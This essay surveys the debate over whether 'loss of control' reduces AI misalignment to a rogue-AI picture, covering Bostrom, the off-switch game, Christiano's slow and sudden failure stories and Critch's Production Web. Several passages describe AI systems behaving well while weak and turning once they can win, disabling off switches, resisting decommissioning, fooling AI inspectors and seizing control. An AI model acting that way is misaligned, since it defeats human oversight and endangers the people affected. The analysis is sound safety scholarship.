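# Does "loss of control" reduce AI misalignment to the threat of a rogue AI?

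## The phrase, the picture and the failures said to be missing

"Loss of control" is the term that governments, AI companies and researchers use for situations in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. Writers differ over how much the term covers. They usually discuss it together with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. For example, if a developer rewards a system using a poor measure of the intended result, the system may learn to score well on the measure without achieving the result. A system can be misaligned in this sense without hiding, escaping or resisting people.

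Since 2023 officials and laboratories have often described the danger from misaligned AI as a loss of control. Critics object that the phrase makes people picture a machine in revolt and overlook misaligned systems that stay in use and give their operators no trouble. Defenders answer that the phrase has always covered more than revolt, or that revolt deserves the attention because nobody could undo a successful one.

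Two other common terms are "takeover" and "treacherous turn." Takeover means that AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses the word only for cases where AI systems actively seize power, and sets aside the case where widespread AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and shape. A treacherous turn is one route to takeover, in which a misaligned system behaves well while it is weak and turns on its operators once it can win.

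### The picture before 2019

Fiction supplied much of the imagery. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up a panel on long-term futures in 2008, it referred in the terms of reference to popular films about "the loss of control of intelligent machines". The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), again tied the phrase to novels and films about robots in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. Their panellists doubted that any large-scale loss of control would happen, and suggested that scientists explain to the public why it was unlikely.

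Outside the professional societies, a few people took the possibility more seriously. One proposal was to seal an advanced AI in hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replied that a mind far beyond the human level would persuade its keepers to let it out. In 2002 he tested this by playing the AI in a private text chat with a volunteer gatekeeper that lasted at least two hours. He would owe the gatekeeper $10 if he failed, and $20 in a second test that July. He persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out both times and refused to reveal how. Two games with secret transcripts and a human playing the AI are very weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

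The best-known version of the picture is a story Bostrom told in *Superintelligence* (2014) to introduce the treacherous turn. Automated cars and military drones have accidents, engineers make them smarter, and the accidents become rarer, so everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. A research team then tests a much more general system in a sandbox, a closed environment cut off from the world. The system cooperates, and more so as it gets smarter, so the team lets it out. The lesson from the cars fails here because a system with harmful goals would also behave well as long as its operators could stop it. Bostrom wrote, "When dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". If he is right, good behavior in the sandbox is weak evidence about behavior outside.

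Bostrom also warned against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might accept its own termination because it calculates that its programmers would build a successor with similar goals. Another AI, with the goal of making its sponsor happy, might have no plan at first. It might give helpful answers and earn money for years, until it became capable enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. Both stories still lead to a system that nobody can stop, and in that sense they belong to the rogue-AI picture, in which one or more AI systems escape, resist or attack their operators.

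The remaining element is the off switch. In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine would try to preserve itself as a by-product of its other goals, even without malice or a survival instinct, because it cannot finish its task once it has stopped running. Stuart Russell made the same point with a joke about a robot that must stay alive to fetch the coffee.

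Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this into a small mathematical model. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. It can act at once and bypass the human, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, in which case the human either allows it (U) or presses the off switch (0). The robot aims to maximise the human's benefit but is unsure what U is. Write π(U) for the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is then

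Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0),

the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative.

Suppose the robot puts a 60% chance on U = 10 and a 40% chance on U = −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is worth 6, because she blocks the bad cases, so Δ is 4 and the robot leaves the switch working. Now suppose the robot is certain that U = 10 and the human wrongly presses the switch one time in ten. Waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should build machines that are uncertain about their objectives. However, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an extension of this work, proves that when human and machine each see only part of the situation, the machine may have reason to disable the switch even if the human is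 perfectly rational.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, explains most clearly why this picture has alarmed people more than ordinary accidents do. A plane crash or a nuclear meltdown does terrible damage, but the damage "remains passive", whereas a capable agent with the wrong objectives would work against the people trying to contain it. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5%, an estimate he called highly unstable and later raised to more than 10%. He said he was studying power-seeking "as opposed to 'misalignment' more broadly", so the narrowing that critics complain about was, in his case, deliberate.

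### One phrase, several scopes

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating the phrase "loss of control", the picture of a rogue AI, and what the phrase covers in laws and tests.

Engineers used "loss of control" long before people in AI policy did, usually for failures that didn't involve a machine with aims of its own. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, collected examples from other industries. In aviation the term can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path. In car safety it can mean a rotation that carries the vehicle off the driver's course, and in the nuclear industry a runaway chain reaction such as the one at Chernobyl. The phrase was also somewhat broad in its early use within AI. Eric Horvitz (2014), in *Reflections and Framing*, listed "Loss of control of AI systems" among the topics for a hundred-year study at Stanford.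 He mentioned both a fast escalation and "a slow, insidious course of refinement", though both ended in a superintelligence.

Written definitions of "loss of control" vary widely in scope. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), limited it to systems outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". A bill that two US senators introduced the same year is worded broadly enough to cover any system that pursues goals its designers did not intend. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) described the term as "poorly defined to date". On the loosest reading, a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails already counts.

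Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, found that most discussion concerns takeover by capable, misaligned systems. They traced the problem to the lack of a definition of control itself. People who write about losing control generally mean control of the AI, but Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals". By that standard, a society can lose control of its food supply or public services through disruption, even if no AI gains control of them. A drawback is that this definition covers a great many misfortunes, and Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. A regulator who adopted it would still need some way to decide which losses call for special measures.

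### The narrowing argument

The critics' case, the narrowing argument, has four premises:

1. The phrase "loss of control" makes people think of an agent that resists its operators.
2. The people who write definitions, design tests and set budgets follow that image.
3. Some serious misalignment involves no resistance, and so these people fail to notice it.
4. Such failures matter as much as takeover.

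Evidence that "loss of control" makes people think of a rebel AI is easy to find. *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction*, an article by the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, opens with "rogue AI", HAL 9000 and Skynet. A British government paper of October 2023 discussed, among other things, people handing critical roles to misaligned AI. Gizmodo's report on the paper, *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control*, turned this into a scenario of "rogue autonomous AI". These articles tell us about the public, but they are poor guides to how specialists understand the phrase.

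It is harder to establish whether officials and funders follow the image. Bengio and colleagues wrote in their 2025 report that the commonly discussed scenarios require a system to have capabilities that let it undermine human control, and to use them. An evaluator who starts from these requirements will look for evasion and sabotage. The essay *Can we make AI alignment framing less wrong?* argues more broadly that control now dominates thinking about alignment at the leading laboratories and crowds out other accounts of what good behaviour would be. Its evidence is the laboratories' published language, which shows what they emphasise but not how they spend their money. Other documents go beyond the image. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in 2026, has seven warning indicators, two of which need no rebellion: competent pursuit of a goal that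 only looked right in training, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour after deployment.

The claim about unnoticed failures combines two claims, that an AI can be misaligned without resisting control and that people will miss the problem. The first is surely true, and Paul Christiano was already describing catastrophic versions of such misalignment in 2019. But a system that never resists may still attract complaints, audits and lawsuits, so critics must also show, case by case, that these channels miss the problem or catch it too late. One such argument concerns gradual disempowerment, humanity's slow loss of influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes proponents of this argument, who hold that it could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking".

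The comparison with takeover depends partly on values and partly on recoverability, meaning whether people can still notice a failure and undo it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) deliberately uses a narrow definition because catastrophic cases "merit different treatment and urgency", though it acknowledges that other scenarios are concerning.

Defenders of the phrase reject different parts of the critics' argument. Some say the phrase has always included slow and quiet failures, so they deny that it brings to mind only a rebellious AI. Others cite broad legal definitions to deny that policy follows that image. Those who trust audits and complaints deny that failures without resistance go unnoticed, and those who put irreversible outcomes first deny that such failures matter as much as takeover.

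### An agent, an adviser and a ministry

Three invented cases help to keep these disagreements apart.

In the first case, an AI agent copies itself out of its developer's systems. It finds credentials on an internal server, sends its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to rented machines elsewhere, and keeps running there. This fits the rogue-AI picture exactly. But if the developer finds and deletes the copy within the hour, little harm follows, and Stix and colleagues would class the event as a "deviation", their mildest category, for events that cause some harm but are relatively easy to contain. Escape falls far short of takeover, and how far depends on what the copy can do before anyone finds it.

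The second case is a deployed adviser that slightly slants its advice. Suppose it helps people choose pensions and leans towards plans that feel good on the day of the conversation, because its training rewarded high customer ratings. If ten million people consult it each month and the slant alters one decision in a hundred, it changes 100,000 decisions a month, yet hardly any customer can point to a wrong answer. The operators can switch it off at any time and it never interferes with the switch, so a test for resistance to shutdown would find nothing. The reassuring result of the off-switch game doesn't apply here either, because it depends on a human who knows whether the proposed action is good for her, and these operators do not know. This is quiet misalignment, which is misaligned behaviour in a system that stays in use and never openly resists.

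A defender of the rogue-AI picture can still argue that it covers the adviser. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a 2024 wiki page on existential risk, quotes the researcher Richard Ngo, who imagined AI assistants that give their users "biased information" and gather responsibilities until they effectively control large corporations. In its first months, that scenario could look the same from outside as an adviser whose slant has no plan behind it. The disagreement is over whether the slant would deserve serious attention if nothing further came of it.

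The third case is a ministry that delegates decisions until no official can overrule them. It first delegates sorting benefit claims, then ruling on them, then setting the budget from the rulings. Each step saves time and, as far as anyone can measure, reduces errors. The staff who knew how to check a ruling retire, and nobody replaces them. Jacob Steinhardt anticipated this outcome in a passage that GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) quoted under the heading "Loss of control of advanced agents". He warned that if autonomous systems took over executive functions in government or the economy, people might lose the ability to understand or intervene, which could mean "a loss of sovereignty". The rest of that section was mostly about Bostrom's superintelligent agent.

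The ministry's systems need not be misaligned in any obvious way, and none of them seizes anything. AI Impacts sets out the underlying reasoning, which is that AI becomes better at making decisions, people hand it most decisions because competence matters, and humans lose control of the future. It also gives the main objection, that people do not generally become disempowered by owning software far more capable than they are, even if it makes many decisions in carrying out their will. The objection holds as long as somebody can tell when the software has stopped carrying out their will, and the ministry staff who could tell have retired. The minister keeps the legal power to reverse any ruling and could still switch the whole system off, but switching it off would stop benefit payments the same day.

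## 2019–2020: Two stories of AI failure without a surprise attack

The ministry that can no longer check its own rulings resembles a scenario in *What failure looks like*, which Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, posted online in March 2019. Christiano (2019) thought failure would probably not come from a powerful and malicious AI system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity. He told two other stories. In Part I, which he called "going out with a whimper", society gradually loses the ability to steer itself. In Part II, which he called "going out with a bang", AI systems that have quietly gathered influence stop cooperating.

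Both stories assume that people have failed to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their creators want. Christiano did not estimate the probability of that failure in the post, but he said in the comments that his median expectation was for people to solve the problem, or at least solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Part I: getting what people can measure

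In Christiano's first example, someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many methods of persuasion and repeat whichever ones work. Helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because the helper can't quickly see whether the help was any good and so has to understand the question. Christiano draws similar contrasts between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported life satisfaction and helping them live well.

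People and institutions already find the measurable half of each pair easier. Christiano argued that machine learning widens the gap because it tries a vast number of strategies and keeps those that score well. People will harness it by choosing proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as reported crime for safety. A proxy can serve well for years and then stop tracking what it stands for. If a police force scores its software by the number of crimes that victims report, extra patrols lower the number, but so does a longer reporting form that makes victims give up, and a program that searches widely enough will find that strategy.

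An official would notice the longer form and forbid it, and Christiano expected such repairs to work for a while. But each repair removes only a trick that somebody noticed. In his account the repairs eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, so people automate them, and the automated repairs again aim at something measurable. By then companies make their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces hide their failures and suppress complaints. Investors try to change the world with their money, and their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Large attempts at reform meet opposition from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals".

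Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, much of the public vaguely senses a problem, and populist movements push for reform without a clear target. A state that gives up the AI systems falls behind economically and militarily. Educated observers are unsure whether anything is wrong, because people really do get richer for a while and the forces that take control away from them look much like corporate lobbying. Looking prosperous is also one of the measurable goals the systems pursue. In the end, people lose any real ability to influence where society is heading.

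No AI system in this story escapes or attacks anyone. The opposition to reform comes closest to the rogue-AI picture, but it is the combined effect of many systems pursuing their own narrow goals, and no system needs to plan it.

### Part II: systems that seek influence

The bang begins in training, when a developer tests an enormous number of policies (ways for a system to behave) and keeps the ones that perform well. Eventually some of these policies will understand the world well enough to adapt their behaviour to a goal. One might do its job because it has the goal its developer intended. Another might do the same job and score just as well because its goal is to expand its own influence, and good performance leads to wider use.

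Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. Many goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target, which suggests that influence-seekers are common among the possible policies. But developers modify successful policies gradually, so they may arrive at a system that does roughly the right thing before any candidate is sophisticated enough to do well by pretending. He still found it very plausible that influence-seeking would emerge by default, and thought it possible, though less likely, that it would emerge almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

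This mechanism differs from Omohundro's, which starts from a goal that the machine already has. John Maxwell, a commenter, raised the example of a simulated racing boat that had learned to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. He argued that a boat seeking influence would have finished the race to please its supervisors. Christiano answered that he was mostly worried about selection producing influence-seeking inside a system, and much less about a system reasoning from an assigned goal that influence would be useful. Neither man offered evidence about how often selection produces influence-seeking.

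Influence-seeking AI systems would be hard to root out. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, they reward seeming straightforward. Inspection works only while the inspectors can outthink the systems they inspect. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the inspectors must be AI systems too, and they are also selected for seeming straightforward.

At first the influence-seekers provide useful services, earn money for their owners and give reasonable policy advice. Now and then one fails openly: an automated company takes the money and runs, or a law-enforcement system seizes resources and tries to prevent its own decommissioning. People fix these small failures, but Christiano warned that if they do it well, they may never see a medium-sized failure that might have persuaded them to adopt a larger remedy.

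Good behaviour is the best route to influence for influence-seeking AI systems until society could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. After that point it may not be. Christiano expected the trigger to be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail and make the shock worse. The larger shock pushes other systems into conditions unlike those of their training, where they fail as well, and frightened people add failures of their own. Many ordinary disasters cascade in this way, but for Christiano the key difference was that powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards, and people could probably not get rid of them.

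He also described a version without obvious destruction. As armies, police forces and bureaucracies automate, their leaders come to depend on complicated machinery. One day military leaders give an order and nothing happens. Their emergency response runs through the same machinery and may fail for the same reason.

Christiano described an outcome in which "humans totally lose control". He rejected the surprise attack by a single system but still described a takeover. In a review in the post's comments, Zack Davis called Part II the classic treacherous turn, "but piecemeal across Society in different systems".

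The piecemeal version needs an explanation of why many systems would turn at the same time. Richard Ngo argued in the same discussion that the influence-seekers with the most power also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have reason to police each other. He noted that every world leader could launch a coup on the same day and nobody could undo it, but that doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied with the example of China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without strong coordination. Ngo thought a joint turn was easy to imagine if each system had the power of a country, but difficult if each had the power of a company. He later reread the post, complained that it gave no idea what the failing systems would be doing or why people could not recover, and lowered his credence in the scenario.

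All of this assumes that AI spreads through the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly capable. *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion* (Pace, 2020) expressed this as a condition that the world economy must double over four years before it ever doubles in one. Christiano wrote that with fast enough progress, his expectations "start to look more like the caricature". He thought the basic problems would be the same but would occur inside an AI laboratory. So someone who expects a sudden jump in capability can accept most of his reasoning and still expect something close to the rogue-AI picture.

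### The missing robot army

Dylan Matthews wrote about the post for the news site Vox. He read Part I as a story of "human irrelevance" and took the influence in Part II to mean skill at persuading people. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, blamed Christiano's wording, arguing in the comments that such phrasing misleads readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control of the world. He thought that any army worth having by then would consist of robots, and that AI systems with bad goals would end up controlling it.

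Christiano agreed that Vox had misunderstood what he meant by "influence". He had "controls the military" in mind as a central example, and said he should change the word. But he did not want to emphasise the army. He argued that people would lose before AI forces could defeat a united humanity, so a story about a military contest makes unity look like a solution when it only buys time. Shulman replied that readers also need to know that the story ends with AI in control of the means of coercion. Christiano then accepted that he had miscommunicated the end state, and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement.

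They disagreed more about Part I. Christiano thought developers could probably build systems that really avoid killing people, for example by training them to take actions that produce videos human raters find acceptable. Even after society had gone badly wrong, the videos would still look fine. Shulman pointed out that Christiano had written about how such a system could tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that he was picturing the most probable failures, in which people have solved enough of the problem to avoid the most overt ones. He also worried that people who think "don't kill everyone" is the hard part of specifying a goal become optimistic about solutions he considered totally inadequate.

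He then conceded that he expected a robot takeover soon after the events of Part I, perhaps about a year later, because AI progress would by then be extremely rapid. He called Part I misleading in that respect, and explained that he had focused on the slow period because it contained the last chance to prevent the disaster. The whimper, as he understood it, is therefore a poor example of a catastrophe without a takeover.

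The Vox article also fits poorly with the narrowing argument, which implies that readers will see rebellion everywhere. Matthews's account instead gave takeover too small a role. But this is only one article, and he was summarising a long post that began by dismissing the idea of a malicious machine, whereas the narrowing argument is about a short phrase that people usually meet on its own.

Shulman doubted that a half-controlled world could last. He thought people with fairly well aligned AI would use it to build better aligned AI and reverse most of the damage, while people who could no longer reverse it would lose nearly everything. He could imagine one exception, a patchwork in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's systems remain under human control. By insisting on spelling out the end state, he anticipated the defences of the takeover picture that others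 wrote in 2022 and 2023.

Dai feared that one vivid story would stick in readers' minds and that they would take it for the main or only AI risk. He listed scenarios the post had left out, including AI-powered propaganda that makes everyone effectively insane, and groups of people who settle space with the help of their AIs and build terrible utopias. He also still found the stereotyped catastrophe quite plausible. Christiano replied that he was describing only what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, and that several of Dai's scenarios were different problems. That is a fair account of the post's scope, but it does not address Dai's worry, because readers often remember a story but forget its scope. The narrowing argument is the same complaint applied to the rogue-AI picture.

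### Is Part I anything new?

Zvi Mowshowitz asked in the comments whether Part I described the future or the present. Institutions chased what they could measure long before machine learning, and he thought existing systems had already made this much worse. Tobias Baumann agreed that organisations often optimise for what is easy to measure, but he did not see why advanced AI should make the problem worse, since a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano accepted that AI need not prefer measurable goals, but his claim was about machine learning as people then practised it, which mostly meant trying many things and doing more of what worked.

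These exchanges raise the question of whether Part I describes a failure of AI or of institutions. The police software is misaligned if the chief wants less crime and it delivers fewer reports instead. But if the chief wants a better figure for the next budget hearing, the software has done what its user intended, and the fault lies with whoever rewards the figure. Christiano's examples include both kinds of failure. The advisers deceive the investors they are supposed to serve, while a company's software that captures regulators may be doing what the shareholders want.

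In a December LessWrong post, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, Grue_Slinky (2019) raised three objections. The first was that people typically apply a new method too widely, notice where it fails, and stop. His example was the mathematician George Dantzig, who used an optimisation method he had invented in the 1940s to plan his own diet. The computer's answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, got a plan with 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after a few more rounds went back to common sense. Grue_Slinky also saw no particular sign of Part I in the world of 2019, and he asked why ease of measurement should matter more than other limits of machine learning, such as its need for enormous amounts of data.

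Dantzig's case was easier than the Part I scenario because he could decline the computer's advice and because 500 gallons of vinegar is obviously absurd, whereas a falling crime figure looks like success. One commenter answered that Part I applies only when AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, and that this has no historical precedent. This defends the scenario against Grue_Slinky's historical argument, but it also means that a lack of visible harm in 2019 is little evidence for or against the scenario. Grue_Slinky's third objection was stronger, because Christiano had already conceded to Baumann that the measurement problem might not persist in later kinds of AI.

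The economist Robin Hanson had already criticized the post on economic grounds in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). In economics, an "agent" carries out a task for a "principal", and an agent who knows things the principal cannot see can extract extra pay or benefits, called agency rents. Hanson read Christiano as predicting that these rents would grow until people were catastrophically worse off. He expected them to scale with the value of the work, so that people who get twice as much from AI lose about twice as much to it and still come out ahead. He said that research on agents does not find smarter ones to be worse, and that its models usually produce modest rents even though they assume perfectly rational agents. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing someone to run the kingdom, and thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with a more capable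 steward.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson put this objection to Christiano, and *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) quotes his reply. He denied that his scenario needed unusually high rents. AI systems would collect ordinary rents and gain influence from them, and people would still be richer in absolute terms unless a conflict followed. He compared this to the way a rising China makes Americans better off. But people would have a smaller share of influence over the future. For example, if people's wealth doubles while AI systems come to own nine times as much as people do, people are twice as rich as before but hold a tenth of all wealth.

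Carlier and Davidson concluded that the economic research neither refutes nor supports Christiano's story. It measures what an agent extracts while doing a job, not what the agent later does with those gains. It also rarely covers cases like Hanson's child monarch. Despite a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent, though they did not describe how they had searched. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out an unforeseen catastrophe. They still thought that new models could show how large the rents of AI agents would be.

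Christiano's clarification answers Hanson, but it makes Part I harder to present as a catastrophe. Carlier and Davidson reported Ben Garfinkel's observation that since the industrial revolution people seem to have relied on more and more proxies, and optimised them harder, while life kept getting better. That counts against a Part I in which life gets steadily worse, but less so against a future of comfortable people who no longer decide anything important. One commenter on Grue_Slinky's post pictured Part I this way, with everyone leading a great life and humanity losing more than 99% of the future's potential value. He added that none of the about six people he had asked, all interested in AI safety, had pictured it that way. If the comfortable version is right, the harm depends on how much one cares about humanity's share of the long-term future, and a critic could reasonably hold different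 values on that question.

### Could the slow failure become permanent?

Sam Clarke, who worked on the question during a research fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, noticed that no AI directly causes human extinction in Part I. It therefore counts as an existential catastrophe only if the world gets stuck in it. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, proposed five ways in which that could happen:

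1. Competition makes it costly for any one organisation to stop. A police chief who gives up a flawed crime-prediction tool may see recorded crime rise and lose the job.
2. People who profit from the systems oppose regulation. Clarke's example was Facebook, which spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019.
3. The public cannot tell whether the systems are harmful, because every clear measure is improving.
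4. Society comes to depend on the systems and can no longer function without them.
5. The systems themselves oppose attempts to fix them.

Clarke thought the first three mainly explained delay and relied on the last two to make the failure permanent. One of his historical cases was climate change, which has involved competition, lobbying and ambiguity, though any permanence would come from physics. Another was farming, which arguably made human life worse but persisted because it was productive and people lost the skills of hunting and gathering. In a third, the British colonisation of New Zealand, each Maori chief needed guns because rivals had them, and trade helped at first. Later the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the post, found this last case the closest to how he expected an AI failure to go. It is also the case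 in which an outside party took power by force, so it fits Part II at least as well as Part I.

Dependence could trap people without any such party, as in the ministry example. But dependence alone makes repair difficult without preventing it. YouTube's recommendation algorithm at first maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback while people kept using the site. A society that depends on its AI systems might improve them in the same way, if someone can still see what is wrong.

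Clarke and Shah disagreed over that proviso. Clarke argued that machine-learning systems are harder to inspect than human institutions, which people can see into to some extent. That is how it eventually emerged that officers had manipulated figures under CompStat, the New York police's crime-statistics system. Shah replied that machine-learning systems are easier to inspect than human minds, so replacing one official with a system would not make an institution more opaque, although replacing the whole institution with a single system probably would. Clarke agreed that Part I fits the replacement of individuals better, but suspected that competition would push institutions made of AI systems towards designs that people find harder to follow.

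If repair is expensive but still possible, only the fifth mechanism makes the failure permanent, and it requires AI systems that work against correction. Christiano later took much the same view, describing the catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, which he thought was the main way the problem would become permanent. On that reading, institutions cause much of the damage in Part I, and misaligned AI makes it irreversible. In Andrew Critch's 2021 stories, institutions play a much larger part in the failure.

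### What kind of AI the slow story needs

Pace headed Part I "Failure by loss of control" and Part II "Failure by enemy action". So in July 2020, at least one person close to the debate used "loss of control" for a failure in which AI systems try to do their jobs well and none of them rebel. This supports the defenders who say the phrase has always covered slow failures. Commenters accepted the first heading more readily than the second. One objected that "enemy" suggests an AI that hates people, whereas Christiano was concerned with systems that people accidentally train badly. The commenter proposed "influence-seeking AIs" instead.

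In a January 2021 post, Richard Ngo wrote about the risks of "narrow, non-agentic AI". An agentic system pursues goals through its own actions, while a non-agentic one only answers or calculates when somebody uses it. A comment under Pace's summary gives the opposite description of Part I, citing an exchange between Ngo and Christiano. Its heading describes the AI systems there as "NOT" narrow or non-agentic. If they were only tools, Part I would be almost entirely an institutional failure, since people would be choosing the wrong measures and using good tools to pursue them. If they are agents whose goals are proxies, they are misaligned themselves and could act against a government that tried to change those goals.

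Clarke took the second view in his short 2021 summary of Christiano's post. Both of his versions begin with "many agentic AI systems", and Part I ends with humanity either extinct or mostly disempowered. Donald Hobson had gone further in a comment on Clarke's earlier post. He argued that almost any simple goal destroys people if a powerful enough system pursues it, because very few of the states that score highly contain people. A crime-reduction system with enough power could end crime by rewiring human brains.

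Clarke expected Part I to be somewhat less severe than Part II. A poor proxy still has some connection to what people wanted, so a system pursuing it might leave them alone. The systems in Part II have arbitrary goals and no reason to keep anyone alive. But he thought that even in Part I, people would almost certainly have very little chance of ever gaining control over their future.

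## 2021: Catastrophe with no single AI to blame

In Christiano's 2019 stories, the trouble starts with AI systems that have the wrong goals. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that competition among the companies using such systems could matter just as much. In March 2021 he published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), a set of stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or AI system is the cause. A multipolar failure is a catastrophe that many interacting AI systems and institutions produce together, in a world with several AI-enabled powers instead of one.

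### The Production Web

Critch's main story, the Production Web, begins with a new algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing companies use it to build management assistants, which analyze a firm's cash flows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also manage their staff directly and even settle some conflicts. Companies that automate little of their decision-making fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes even chief executives.

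The most automated companies are also the fastest at making deals, and they begin to trade with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join up with robotic factories that can build almost anything. Together they form a network that can operate without input from outside companies. One of them builds an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

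Each company now roughly maximises production in its sector. Its real objective is a large, opaque network of parameters that its developers tuned early on to produce good business practices. Goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail needed for an audit. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The companies are also hard to take to court, because antitrust law is based on consumer welfare and consumers are better off.

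People eventually agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, but by then the facilities are everywhere, well defended and essential to daily life. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people cannot survive.

Most of this story does not resemble the rogue-AI picture, because no system escapes or needs a secret plan. The picture fits better at the end, when people want to stop the factories but cannot get past their defences.

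Critch then retold the story in versions that differ in their details but all end in extinction. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax the rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or decline. Officials who want to shut the network down would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. A much faster version starts with automated trading organisations that deal in a new digital currency. Within a year they are building 100,000 free houses a day and running news sites that cover them favourably, and in the second year three of the organisations divide up the Earth.

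He did the same with war. In the first version, two countries each build an AI system to detect an attack and retaliate automatically, and one system malfunctions. In the second, people decide whether to retaliate, but they have public orders to do so whenever the system reports an attack, and the malfunctioning system reports one falsely. Keeping people in the loop changes nothing in this case, because each country still deters the other by threatening to annihilate it.

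### A process that continues whoever takes part

These versions share what Critch called a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to continue whichever agents carry out its parts. His example was a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people may lead at different times without changing the destination. Someone who wants to keep one friend away may even find it easier to change the whole group's mind than hers.

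Competitive pressure to produce drives the Production Web. Faster producers grow, and slower ones, eventually including people, disappear. It makes little difference whether managers or engineers are replaced first. Critch therefore argued that aligning or shutting down one AI system or one company would not be enough.

Critch offered two explanations of the disaster. In the first, many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part. In the second, competition gradually excluded people from controlling the world and then from existing. He considered both true, in the way that chemistry and biology both describe the human body, but they suggest different remedies. The first suggests giving every agent strong preferences against harming humanity, while the second suggests reducing competitive pressure and finding better ways for rivals to cooperate. He wanted both remedies,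 but worried, with some basis, that researchers who thought about extinction in technical terms rarely studied the second explanation. For instance, the report Carlsmith published the next month concentrated on power-seeking agents.

One later reviewer called the post among the most important on the subject because it showed that AI risk "doesn't require an agent to take over the whole world". Another replied that the biggest problems do involve agents and that the post distracted from them. The first reviewer was also unconvinced by some of the post's assumptions. Companies in Critch's scenario nearly always adopt the most efficient option, but the reviewer objected that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel.

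### Would an aligned chief executive ruin its owners?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the management assistants were not aligned with the people who owned them. If so, the story showed many cases of ordinary misalignment, and she could not see why it called for a new kind of alignment research. Critch asked her to name a decision in the story that proved a system was badly misaligned with its owner.

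Christiano argued that competition explains why a company produces and invests a lot, but not why the proceeds never reach its shareholders. An aligned AI chief executive that saw disaster coming could explain the situation to the board and ask for help. When food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to supply its factories with electricity. Christiano asked which decisions such an executive would make as its company stopped benefiting people.

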